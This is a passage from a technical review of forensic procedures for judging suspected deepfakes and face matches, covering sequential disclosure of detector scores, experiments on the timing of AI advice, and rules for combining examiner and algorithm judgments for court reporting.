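A version number lets the court check whether the error rates were measured on the same version of the software that the examiner used. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, wants standards bodies to set guidelines on transparency and updates for detection tools. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes planned guidelines under which laboratories would retest their tools after any update. The tests would include low-quality surveillance footage and files that social media platforms have compressed.

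The report needs to state the detector's hit and false alarm rates at the threshold in use, because an AUROC does not give the likelihood ratio of a flag. In the invented report, that ratio is 72 ÷ 24 = 3. A vendor's test on clean video might have given a ratio of 8.

The last row is needed because examiners can run several detectors and mention only the one that supports their opinion. The National Commission on Forensic Science wanted reports to include conflicting results, limitations and possible sources of error. In Ali's test, one detector flagged 5.5% of real photographs, but at least one of the three flagged 20.7%. An examiner who runs all three and reports whichever one flags the image will wrongly flag real photographs at the higher rate, but the court will see only the lower rate for the reported detector.

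Only the earlier opinion can count as separate from the score, and even that opinion may share errors with the score. In the example, the later opinion is stronger although the examiner found nothing new. The increase probably came from the score, so the court should not count it again.

An examiner who did not record an opinion before seeing the detector's score cannot reliably reconstruct it later, because people have little insight into what influenced their judgments. Without that record, a court knows only that agreement in the first example is worth between 8 (if the examiner copied every answer) and 28.

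## Judging first and seeing the algorithm's output afterwards

Under sequential disclosure, the examiner always records a judgment before seeing the algorithm's output. The experiments so far give little reason to expect this order to make final answers more accurate, but it is the only arrangement that produces a record of the examiner's judgment both before and after seeing the output.

### Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded

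Forensic scientists already have a method for controlling what examiners see and when. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Context Management Toolbox* as Linear Sequential Unmasking, for work that compares a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. The examiner studies the trace, documents its features and states a level of confidence before seeing the suspect's sample. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method limits later changes to that analysis and requires the examiner to document them. This should prevent circular reasoning like that in the Mayfield case, where Mayfield's prints changed what examiners saw.

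Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, in 2021. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) explains that the original version suited visual comparisons and dealt only with bias. LSU-E applies to any forensic decision and is also meant to make experts more consistent. The paper cites a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

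Under LSU-E, a case manager first filters out information that is irrelevant to the task. The examiner starts with the evidence itself and then receives everything else in an order that depends on three criteria:

- Biasing power is how strongly the information might push the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs and knowledge of the person reading it.
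- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

The examiner sees the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a forensic pathologist examines the body before receiving other information. The order matters even when all the information is relevant, because information that an examiner needs can also cause bias, as *Biased and Biasing* points out.

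Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. High ratings mean that the information should come late or not at all. These are some of their suggested ratings:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ranks and other output of a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision about the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
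| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on experiments, and they don't cover deepfake detectors. A detector score resembles both the output of a fingerprint search and another examiner's decision. Those two differ mainly in relevance, and the relevance of detector scores is disputed. But both have high biasing power, so a laboratory can decide to show the score late without first settling whether it is relevant to the task.

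### Examining a suspected deepfake

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) mention in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that Casu and colleagues have already applied LSU-E to deepfake images. For a suspicious video, the procedure could look like this:

1. A case manager removes any detector result from the request and passes on the file with the technical facts the examiner needs, such as the platform it came from.
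2. The examiner studies the video and documents signs for and against manipulation, with frame numbers.
3. The examiner records an opinion and a level of confidence, for example "weak support for fake", and the software locks the entry.
4. The case manager reveals the score, along with the detector's version, threshold and error rates on similar material.
5. The examiner records a second opinion and the reason for any change.
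6. Another examiner judges the video without seeing the score or the first examiner's opinions.

The reason given in step 5 shows whether the examiner changed their judgment because of something in the footage or only because of the score. Suppose the score is 92% and the examiner moves from weak to moderate support for "fake". If the high score is the only reason, the change adds no evidence beyond the score. If the score led the examiner to look again at frames 210 to 240 and notice that the teeth change shape, somebody else can check that observation. However, a person who has just read "92% fake" may also see flaws in ordinary footage, so the other examiner could judge those frames among several other passages, without knowing which of them matters.

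Some changes will have nothing to do with the score, since experts sometimes change their minds when they look at the same material twice. A laboratory could estimate how often this happens by asking examiners to judge some files again without showing them anything new.

The check in step 6 is blind only if the verifier cannot tell what the first examiner concluded. The examiners who verified the Mayfield identification knew their colleague's conclusion, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite studies in which such knowledge makes verifiers more likely to agree. Removing the first opinion from the file is not enough if the laboratory sends only "fake" conclusions for checking, because the verifier can then infer that opinion from the request.

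### Face matching advice on request

Kokje and colleagues tested three ways of delaying advice in their second face matching paper of 2026, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Untrained participants living in Germany judged pairs of frontal greyscale photographs with help from Facenet, which was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often, and the best 10% earned a bonus.

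In one experiment, 80 participants judged 80 pairs with the label on the screen from the start and 80 pairs where they could press a key to see it. They pressed the key on 26.5% of those pairs. The table gives the chance that a typical participant answers a typical pair correctly, estimated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Label | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen from the start | 96% | 69% |
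| Available, but the participant did not ask | 94% | 81% |
| Available, and the participant asked | 97% | 62% |

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two arrangements. By the same method of estimation, making the label optional raised accuracy by about 6.5 points when the algorithm was wrong, which was not a reliable gain, and lowered it by about 0.6 points when the algorithm was right. With an algorithm this accurate, the two changes cancel out:

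0.075 × 6.5 − 0.925 × 0.6 = −0.1 points

Participants chose when to ask for advice, so the last two rows of the table do not show how asking affects a person's judgment. Participants presumably asked when they were unsure, and unsure people need advice more and find it harder to spot a wrong answer. The regression adjusts for some pairs being harder than others, but not for one participant being less sure than another about the same pair.

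Advice on request also limits the evidence, because participants could ask for the label before answering. Their uninfluenced judgments are therefore missing for the pairs where they wanted help.

In another experiment, 77 participants always saw the label, but a similarity rating appeared either from the start or only on request. When the rating was on request, participants asked for it on 12.0% of pairs with a correct label and 19.9% of pairs with a wrong one, so they apparently had some sense of which labels to doubt. Those who asked agreed with the algorithm less. When the label was correct, they also did worse than people who saw the rating from the start.

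Kokje and colleagues conclude that showing ratings only on request reduced overreliance, but the evidence for this is weak. When the label was wrong, people who asked for the rating had the highest average accuracy, but the difference was not reliable. In the regression, which accounts for differences between pairs and between people, their odds of a correct answer were about 8% lower than when the rating was always visible. Only about 92 answers involved both a wrong label and a request, too few to establish whether showing ratings on request reduces overreliance.

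### Advice only after a disagreement

The remaining experiment comes closest to sequential disclosure. Each of 86 participants judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the algorithm's label shown from the start, and 40 by answering first and seeing the label only if the algorithm disagreed. They could then change their answer, and did so in 43.6% of disagreements. Their final accuracy of 93.2% was slightly above the algorithm's 92.5% and did not differ reliably from their accuracy with labels from the start.

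Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject correct advice more often. In this experiment, participants who saw a correct label only after giving a different answer rejected it 41% of the time, compared with 6% when labels were there from the start. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the disagreement rule showed correct labels only to participants who had just answered wrongly, leaving out the many who already agreed with the label. A fair comparison includes every pair, whether or not a label appeared. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages.

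| Answers | Wrong when the algorithm was right (of 3,182) | Wrong when the algorithm was wrong (of 258) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any label | 338 (10.6%) | 66 (25.6%) | 88.3% |
| Final answers, label only after disagreement | 138 (4.3%) | 97 (37.6%) | 93.2% |
| Label from the start | 192 (6.0%) | 73 (28.3%) | 92.3% |

This comparison gives the reverse of the general conclusion. Participants who answered first ended up contradicting the algorithm less often when it was right and repeating its errors more often when it was wrong. The paper reports that they did reliably worse on the pairs the algorithm got wrong. It attributes this to first answers that matched the algorithm's error, because no label then appeared and participants had no reason to think again. But there were 66 such answers, fewer than the 73 errors made when labels appeared from the start.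 The total reached 97 because participants also gave up a correct answer 31 times after seeing a wrong label.

The algorithm was wrong on only nine of the 120 face pairs, so the pattern may not hold for other faces. Still, this experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer first helps people resist an algorithm's errors. It also provides no evidence that commitment makes people stubborn overall, which would be a reasonable worry about examiners who have to sign their first opinion. Participants corrected 200 wrong answers after seeing a label, though they were less confident when making these corrections than when rejecting wrong advice.

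Showing advice only after a disagreement still revealed the algorithm's answer, because participants knew the rule and, when no label appeared, could tell that the algorithm agreed with them.

### Timing in other judgments

Cooper and colleagues compared the two orders for deepfakes in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025). Groh and colleagues could not make this comparison because all their participants judged first. In Cooper's experiment, a large group of online participants looked for deepfakes and received AI advice either while deciding or after an initial evaluation. The advice improved detection, but its timing did not affect performance. The abstract doesn't report how small a difference the experiment could have detected, so a small benefit remains possible. A computational model of the participants' choices suggested that trust mattered instead.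 People's willingness to agree with the AI changed during the task, depending on how capable they expected it to be.

If people simply combine two pieces of information, we would expect them to be equally accurate in either order. Suppose someone's own look at a video favours "real" by three to one, and a label favours "fake" by nine to one. Together, they favour "fake" by three to one, whichever came first. Order can affect the final answer only if it changes something else, such as how long people look or what they notice. Such effects have more time to occur when an examiner spends hours on a recording than when a participant spends seconds.

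In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere tested whether the order of information matters in a different kind of forensic judgment. 308 lay participants assessed the risk that a fictitious offender would commit another crime, using a standard tool that turns facts about a case into a risk score. Some saw only relevant facts, while others also saw irrelevant ones, either before or after using the tool. The irrelevant facts biased the final assessments equally in both cases.

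Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would leave irrelevant facts out, not present them late. They also criticised the researchers for telling participants the correct risk score after they had used the tool, which would not happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists often have no clear rules about which facts are relevant, and that the correct score gave everyone the same starting point. But if irrelevant facts had distorted somebody's use of the tool, the correct score would have undone this before the final assessment, which removed one way in which the order of information could have helped.

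The result shows that late information can still sway a final judgment. An examiner's opinion after seeing the score therefore needs as much caution under sequential disclosure as under any other arrangement. The score can't have influenced the opinion recorded beforehand, so a court can still treat that opinion as a separate finding, apart from any errors the examiner and the algorithm share.

Recording examiners' opinions both before and after they see the score also lets a laboratory measure how the score influences its own staff. If it mixes test files with known answers into the ordinary work, it can count how often examiners correct an error after seeing the score and how often they abandon a correct opinion. In the disagreement experiment, participants corrected 200 errors and abandoned 31 correct opinions. These counts could not be calculated for the participants who saw labels from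 the start.

However, jurors may give the procedure too much credit. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony after learning that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. The extra weight is reasonable for an opinion recorded before the examiner saw the algorithm's score, but an examiner might present only the opinion recorded afterwards and mention that the laboratory uses sequential disclosure.

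### Hidden scores and shuffled lists

In a database search, the examiner has to see the candidates the algorithm selects because there is nothing else to compare, but a laboratory can still hide their ranks and scores. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a colleague of the examiner run the fingerprint search and shuffle the candidates before passing them on. The examiner would compare the prints and record a conclusion before seeing the original ranks and scores, and would have to document and justify any later change to that conclusion.

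Hiding only the scores would probably do little to reduce bias in fingerprint matching, because in the experiment by Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, a print's position on the list influenced examiners but its score did not. Shuffling the list does not completely remove the search's influence, because every face or print on it was selected for its similarity.

The main objection is that ranks save time. How much they save depends on how often the list contains the right person. Take a list of 15 in which the right candidate, if present, is first 95% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any lower place. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the match would make the following number of comparisons on average:

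| Lists that contain the right person | Ranked list | Shuffled list | Extra work from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.2 | 11.5 | 40% |
| 10% | 13.6 | 14.3 | 5% |
| 0.25% | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.1% |

When the right person is absent, the examiner has to go through the whole list, whatever its order. Shuffling would therefore add almost no work in a passport office looking for rare fraud, but a good deal in a fingerprint bureau with many hits. The bureau could reduce the extra work by shuffling only within blocks of five, so that the five highest-ranked prints still come first. If half the lists contained a match, this would add about 12% to the work instead of 40%, though examiners would still know that the first block held the most similar prints.

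The time saving also depends on stopping early, which is not always safe. If the first candidate is a lookalike, an examiner who stops there makes a false identification and never sees the right person further down the list. An examiner who has to go through the whole list saves no comparisons by seeing the ranks first, and can still use them afterwards as a check. For example, an examiner who has picked the candidate ranked fourteenth has a good reason to look again.

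### When examiners run the detector themselves

In a fingerprint bureau, a colleague can run the search, but a media examiner often works alone and has to upload the file to the detector. The simplest remedy is to run the detector last, after recording an opinion. The American journalists in the University of Mississippi study usually worked in roughly this order already. But an examiner under pressure may be tempted to look at the output early, and a handwritten note of the time offers little protection against that.

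Software could enforce this order by analysing the file on arrival, locking the result until the examiner submits an opinion, and recording both times in a log the examiner can't edit. A colleague who knows nothing else about the case could also do this by hand.

The examiner is usually the best person to choose a detector that suits the material, because they may discover, for example, that the picture is authentic but the voice sounds synthetic. They should name the detector and its settings before seeing any result, which makes it harder to try several detectors and report only the one that agrees with their judgment.

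Examiners need tools that display metadata or compression patterns before they can form an opinion, and these tools leave the interpretation to the examiner. A program that marks suspicious regions comes closer to giving a verdict. In the study by Rettinger and colleagues, investigators who used such programs classed many genuine images as manipulated, so it would be safer to view the file without the marks first.

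Sometimes the laboratory can't hide the score from the examiner. A newspaper may have published it, or the client may mention that a website rated the video "97% fake". The examiner should then record what they learned and when. If the finding is important, the laboratory can give the file to someone who doesn't know the score.

### Guidance from forensic bodies

Official guidance supports parts of this procedure, but most of it is too general to settle when an examiner may open a detector's result. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* quotes the National Commission on Forensic Science, which urged examiners to "draw conclusions solely from the physical evidence" and not from other evidence in the case. If a detector score counts as other evidence, it should not affect the examiner's opinion at any stage. If it counts as part of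 the examination, the advice does not cover when the examiner should see it. SWGDE's requests to limit task-irrelevant information and to document work as it happens are consistent with sequential disclosure, but they also leave the timing open.

The FBI offers a precedent for changing the order of work. According to *Biased and Biasing*, its laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach after the Mayfield case, at least partly because the official inquiry had criticised the examiners' circular reasoning.

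*Decision-making at the crime scene*, a 2026 review, found no current guidelines on what investigators should or shouldn't learn before they examine a scene, and says it is unclear how LSU-E could work there in practice. LSU-E is easier to use in a media laboratory, because a video file does not deteriorate while the examiner forms an opinion, and a detector works just as well an hour later.

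## Combining separate human and algorithm judgments by a fixed rule

A laboratory can have an examiner record an opinion before seeing the algorithm's output, then combine the two answers by a rule it chose in advance, such as taking their average. The examiner does not have to revise the opinion after seeing the output, and nobody has to decide during the case how far to trust the algorithm.

### Averaging ratings and match scores

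*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) combined the judgments of 57 facial examiners with those of four algorithms. The examiners had three months and their usual tools to compare 20 difficult pairs of faces. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers rescaled the algorithms' match scores to the same range, then averaged each algorithm's score for a pair with each examiner's rating of that pair.

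The median examiner had an AUROC of 93% alone, and the best algorithm, from 2017, had 96%. Averaging each examiner's judgments with the algorithm's raised the median to 100%, so for at least half of the examiners, every same-person pair had a higher average than every different-person pair. This was better than averaging the judgments of two examiners. Averaging with a 2015 algorithm, which was only about as accurate as students, did not improve the examiners' accuracy.

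The test was small, with 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs. Comparing each same-person pair with each different-person pair gives 96 comparisons, and the best algorithm already got about 92 of them right. A laboratory would also have to decide how high an average must be before it reports a match.

Averaging also makes a result depend less on which examiner gets the case. David White, one of the researchers, notes in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* that individual accuracy ranged from no better than guessing to perfect. He describes the case of Steve Talley, whom US police arrested for bank robberies he had not committed. Talley's estranged ex-wife identified him in security footage, and an FBI facial examiner later supported her identification. Talley spent almost two months in maximum security detention.

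Since 2018, algorithms have improved so much that an equal average can now do harm. If a person and an algorithm err independently, the sensitivity (d′) of their average is roughly:

(d′ of the person + d′ of the algorithm) ÷ √2

Averaging independent judgments from a person and an algorithm with equal weight improves on the algorithm alone only if the person's d′ is more than 41% of the algorithm's. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) uses the term "critical fusion zone" for the range in which a less accurate person can still improve on the algorithm. The median examiner in 2018 was well inside that zone, with a d′ of about 2.1 against 2.5 for the best algorithm. In NIST's recent test, an algorithm outside the top hundred missed about 1% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, which corresponds to a d′ of about 7. A person would need a d′ of about 2.9 to improve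 on it. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because NIST's photographs are probably easier for people too. A weighted average would avoid the loss of accuracy, but a laboratory can set the weights only if it knows how accurate the person and the algorithm are on photographs like those in the case.

### Advised people do about as well as a coin toss

Even a crude rule can combine a person's answer with an algorithm's as well as people do themselves. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed Carragher and Hancock's five experiments and compared participants' sensitivity with the predictions of several statistical models of collaboration. Participants' sensitivity was closest to the predictions of the least efficient models.

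Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had found the same with a task unrelated to faces. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their sensitivity was closest to that of the two least efficient of seven models, whether or not the aid also showed how strong its evidence was.

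The table applies six of those models to one of Carragher and Hancock's groups, whose members judged 76.6% of pairs correctly on their own and then saw labels from a system that was 92.9% accurate. The predictions assume that nobody favours either answer and, in the first three rows, that participants and the system err independently.

| How the two judgments combine | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
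| Average of graded evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 94.9% |
| Equal average of graded evidence | 94.0% |
| Person shifts the criterion ideally after each label | 93.4% |
| The more accurate party always decides | 92.9% |
| Person gives way in 93% of disagreements | 91.7% |
| A coin toss settles each disagreement | 84.8% |
| What participants achieved | 84.0% |

Choosing between the person's answer and the system's by coin toss would give the average of their two accuracies. All six groups with accurate systems scored within about three points of that average, and none scored above it. But participants were not choosing at random. With the system that was right only 54.8% of the time, a coin toss would have cut their accuracy to about 64%, but it stayed near 74%. They seem to have kept many of their own answers whichever system they had, which limited the harm from the inaccurate system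 but also meant they missed most of the benefit of the accurate ones.

### Letting a second person break the tie

Having someone else settle each disagreement is better than tossing a coin. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule, called the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

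The researchers calculated what the rule would have produced, using 10 existing collections of judgments, rather than having people work under it. In these collections, people had worked both with and without AI advice. For each case, the researchers took every possible ordered pair of people who had judged it unaided and added the AI's answer. The collections contained about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people and covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, news headlines, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest.

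The rule was more accurate than people given the algorithm's advice in all 10 collections, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). Some of the original studies also tested advice that came with an explanation, such as highlighted words. In 16 comparisons with people given explained advice, the rule was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

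On the deepfake collection from the experiment by Groh and colleagues, the rule beat advice by 4.6 points (1.1 to 7.8). The gain was 8.4 points for the least accurate third of participants, 4.0 for the middle third, and 0.9 for the most accurate third, though this last gain was not reliable.

If h is the accuracy of each person, a is the accuracy of the AI and all three err independently, the rule's accuracy is:

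ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term the AI is wrong, but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the second person sides with the AI. With the figures for Groh and colleagues' 50 clips of actors, where unaided participants were 66% accurate and the detector 80%:

0.5280 + 0.0871 + 0.1795 = 0.7946

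The rule should be right about 79% of the time, compared with 73% for participants who saw the detector's score and 80% for the detector alone. The predicted gain over showing people the score is about six points, somewhat more than the 4.6 points that Berger and colleagues measured on nearly the same videos.

The formula also shows when the rule can outperform the AI. The AI loses only when both people vote against it, so the rule improves on it if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. Rearranging the formula gives:

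a ÷ (1 − a) < [h ÷ (1 − h)]²

People who are 66% accurate have odds of about 1.94 to 1 of being right. Squaring those odds gives about 3.8 to 1, which is equivalent to 79% accuracy, so the rule beats any AI less accurate than that. The limit rises to 90% if people are 75% accurate, and to 99.6% if they are 94% accurate. Whether the rule is better than using the AI alone depends heavily on how accurate the people are.

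### Errors that people and algorithms share

When the AI was wrong, the fixed rule did about 12 points worse than people advised by the AI and about 17 points worse than unaided people. When the AI was right, the rule did about 10 points better than advised people. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The difference comes from how each method settles disagreements between the person and the AI. Out of every 100 cases, an unaided person disagreed with a correct AI in about 21 and with a wrong AI in about 13.

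| | Disagreements | Advised person ends up right | Second person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21 | 7 (34%) | 15 (71%) |
| AI wrong | 13 | 10 (80%) | 6 (47%) |
| Total | 34 | 17 | 21 |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. They ended up right in about half of the disagreements, again no better than chance. The second person did better overall, but only because the AI was right more often than wrong. Always siding with the AI would also have settled 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly.

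The second person's accuracy dropped from 71% when the AI was right to 47% when it was wrong. It would have been the same in both cases if people and the AI had erred independently, so the cases that mislead an AI also tend to mislead people. Somebody who has not seen the AI's answer can still make the same mistake, and under the rule that person's vote confirms it.

A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), measured this overlap in six collections, including the deepfake videos. It used Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when two parties agree only as often as expected from their accuracies and 1 when they always agree. People's agreement with the machine exceeded chance in every collection. In five of the six, people agreed with each other even more, which is why a machine usually adds more to a person's judgment than another person does. Among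 those five, the difference was smallest for deepfakes, with a median of only 0.09. The detector's judgments were therefore less independent of people's than mach ​ines' judgments were in most of the other tasks.

Even a modest overlap lowers the rule's accuracy. If κ is 0.1 between a person and the detector and 0.2 between two people, the companion paper's formula for correlated judgments puts the rule's accuracy in the deepfake example at 76%, down from 79%. With values of 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy falls to 75%, only two points above that of the advised participants.

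Face matching may suit the rule better. Carragher and Hancock found only partial overlap between the pairs that were hard for their network and those that were hard for people. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared forensic examiners, 10 neural networks and super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces). The groups were similarly accurate but reached their answers differently. Super-recognisers were fast, confident and inclined to answer "same", while examiners were slow and favoured neither answer. The networks differed from both in how they judged similarity. But none of Berger and colleagues' collections involved face matching, so nobody has yet measured how the tie-breaking rule performs there.

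The rule's advantage over advice also depends on how accurate the detector is on new material. If the rule still gained 10.4 points over advice when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, the advantage would disappear at an AI accuracy of about 53%. Individual detectors averaged 53.7% on the videos that volunteers filmed for Postiglione and colleagues.

### Weak human judges

The rule lets two people outvote the AI, so it works badly when people cannot do the task. In one of the collections, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate alone, while the AI was 87% accurate. By the formula, the rule would be about 70% accurate. All three explained conditions that beat the rule came from this collection. The best of them, which beat it by six points, simply showed the AI's label and stated its accuracy.

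Some recent deepfakes present the same problem. Shykula and colleagues' participants answered "fake" to 25% of the clips from the generator LTX 2.3, about as often as they did to real clips. Suppose a detector flags every one of those clips. Under the rule, a clip still passes as real unless at least one of two people calls it fake, and the chance of that is:

1 − 0.75² = 44%

A perfect detector would then catch fewer than half of the fakes. For material like this, testing the detector thoroughly and relying on it would be better than letting people outvote it.

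Suppose a majority vote combines two human reviewers with a face-matching algorithm that is 99.9% accurate. If each reviewer is wrong on 23% of pairs and they err independently, both are wrong on about 5% of pairs. They would outvote the algorithm on nearly all of those, so the vote would be about 95% accurate. That is much better than one reviewer's 77% but much worse than the algorithm alone. An agency that is legally or ethically bound to have a person approve each decision might accept this loss, but it should know how large the loss is.

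### The extra work

When a person judges with an algorithm's advice, each case needs only one person. In Berger and colleagues' collections, the fixed rule needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, and in 42% of the deepfake videos. Part of the rule's advantage over advice could therefore come from the extra person's work. A fairer test on the deepfake videos would also give advice to a second person in 42% of cases, but the researchers did not run one.

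In a laboratory where two examiners already check every case, the rule would save work. The companion paper compared the rule with a majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. The rule needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments and was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate, including 7.9 points on the deepfakes. It was still less accurate than the machine alone in all six collections.

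The rule's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the ties. In the five collections where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided them into three groups by unaided accuracy. With one of the best people as tiebreaker, the rule beat advice by 17 points when the first judge was from the weakest group and by 5.6 when the first judge was from the strongest. With one of the weakest people as tiebreaker, it did one to three points worse than advice. A laboratory with one outstanding examiner should therefore save that person for the disagreements, provided it has identified them by testing, because experience alone is a poor guide to accuracy, as the Australian passport office found.

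A real tiebreaker who receives only disputed files can also infer that either the examiner or the detector called each one fake, without knowing which. The people in these collections did not have that information, and it may make a tiebreaker more suspicious or more careful. The laboratory could hide it by mixing in files on which the examiner and detector agreed. Reviewing those files could also catch errors that the two share, which the rule otherwise never checks.

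The laboratory can also adjust the balance between missed fakes and false accusations by changing the detector's threshold. If the threshold is so high that the detector never flags anything, a verdict of "fake" requires both examiners' votes. If it is so low that the detector flags everything, one examiner's vote is enough. Thresholds in between give intermediate results, whereas a vote among people offers no such control.

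### Explaining the result in court

According to Criminal Legal News, Phillips said that forensic specialists were interested in how examiners could combine their judgments with an algorithm's and explain the combination in reports and testimony. An examiner can describe an average truthfully but may find the average hard to defend. Suppose an examiner rates a pair of faces −1 (slight support for different people) and the algorithm's rescaled score is +3. The average is +1 (slight support for the same person). The examiner can point to differences in the ears and jaw, but these support the opposite conclusion.

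The tie-breaking rule avoids this, because at least one person always holds the opinion that the laboratory reports. That person can list the features that led to it and answer questions about them. But the final verdict doesn't show the individual votes, which can change the strength of the evidence tenfold. The table uses the detector and examiner from the earlier example and assumes that all the judgments are conditionally independent. The detector labels 80% of fakes and 10% of real videos as fake, and the examiner labels 70% of fakes and 20% of real videos as fake.

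| How the verdict "fake" arose | Share of fakes | Share of real videos | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner and detector agree | 56% | 2% | 28 |
| Detector and second examiner outvote the first | 16.8% | 1.6% | 10.5 |
| Both examiners outvote the detector | 9.8% | 3.6% | 2.7 |
| Any of these | 82.6% | 7.2% | 11.5 |

A laboratory that reports only "fake, by our standard procedure" can justify a ratio of 11.5, which is correct on average. But if the detector classed a defendant's video as real, that ratio overstates the evidence by a factor of about four. The report should therefore give each vote, and the defence should be able to question an examiner who was outvoted. A content moderation team needs this detail less because it makes the final decision itself.

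Forensic opinions also do not fit easily into a rule that needs a yes or a no, because examiners often report weak support or no conclusion. In the colonoscopy collections, Berger and colleagues followed the original study in counting uncertain answers as wrong. In the deepfake collection, they randomly assigned answers at the midpoint of the slider to "fake" or "real". Neither method would be acceptable in casework. A laboratory could send every inconclusive opinion to the second examiner, but it would then have to decide what to report if that examiner is also unsure, which Berger and colleagues' results do not address.
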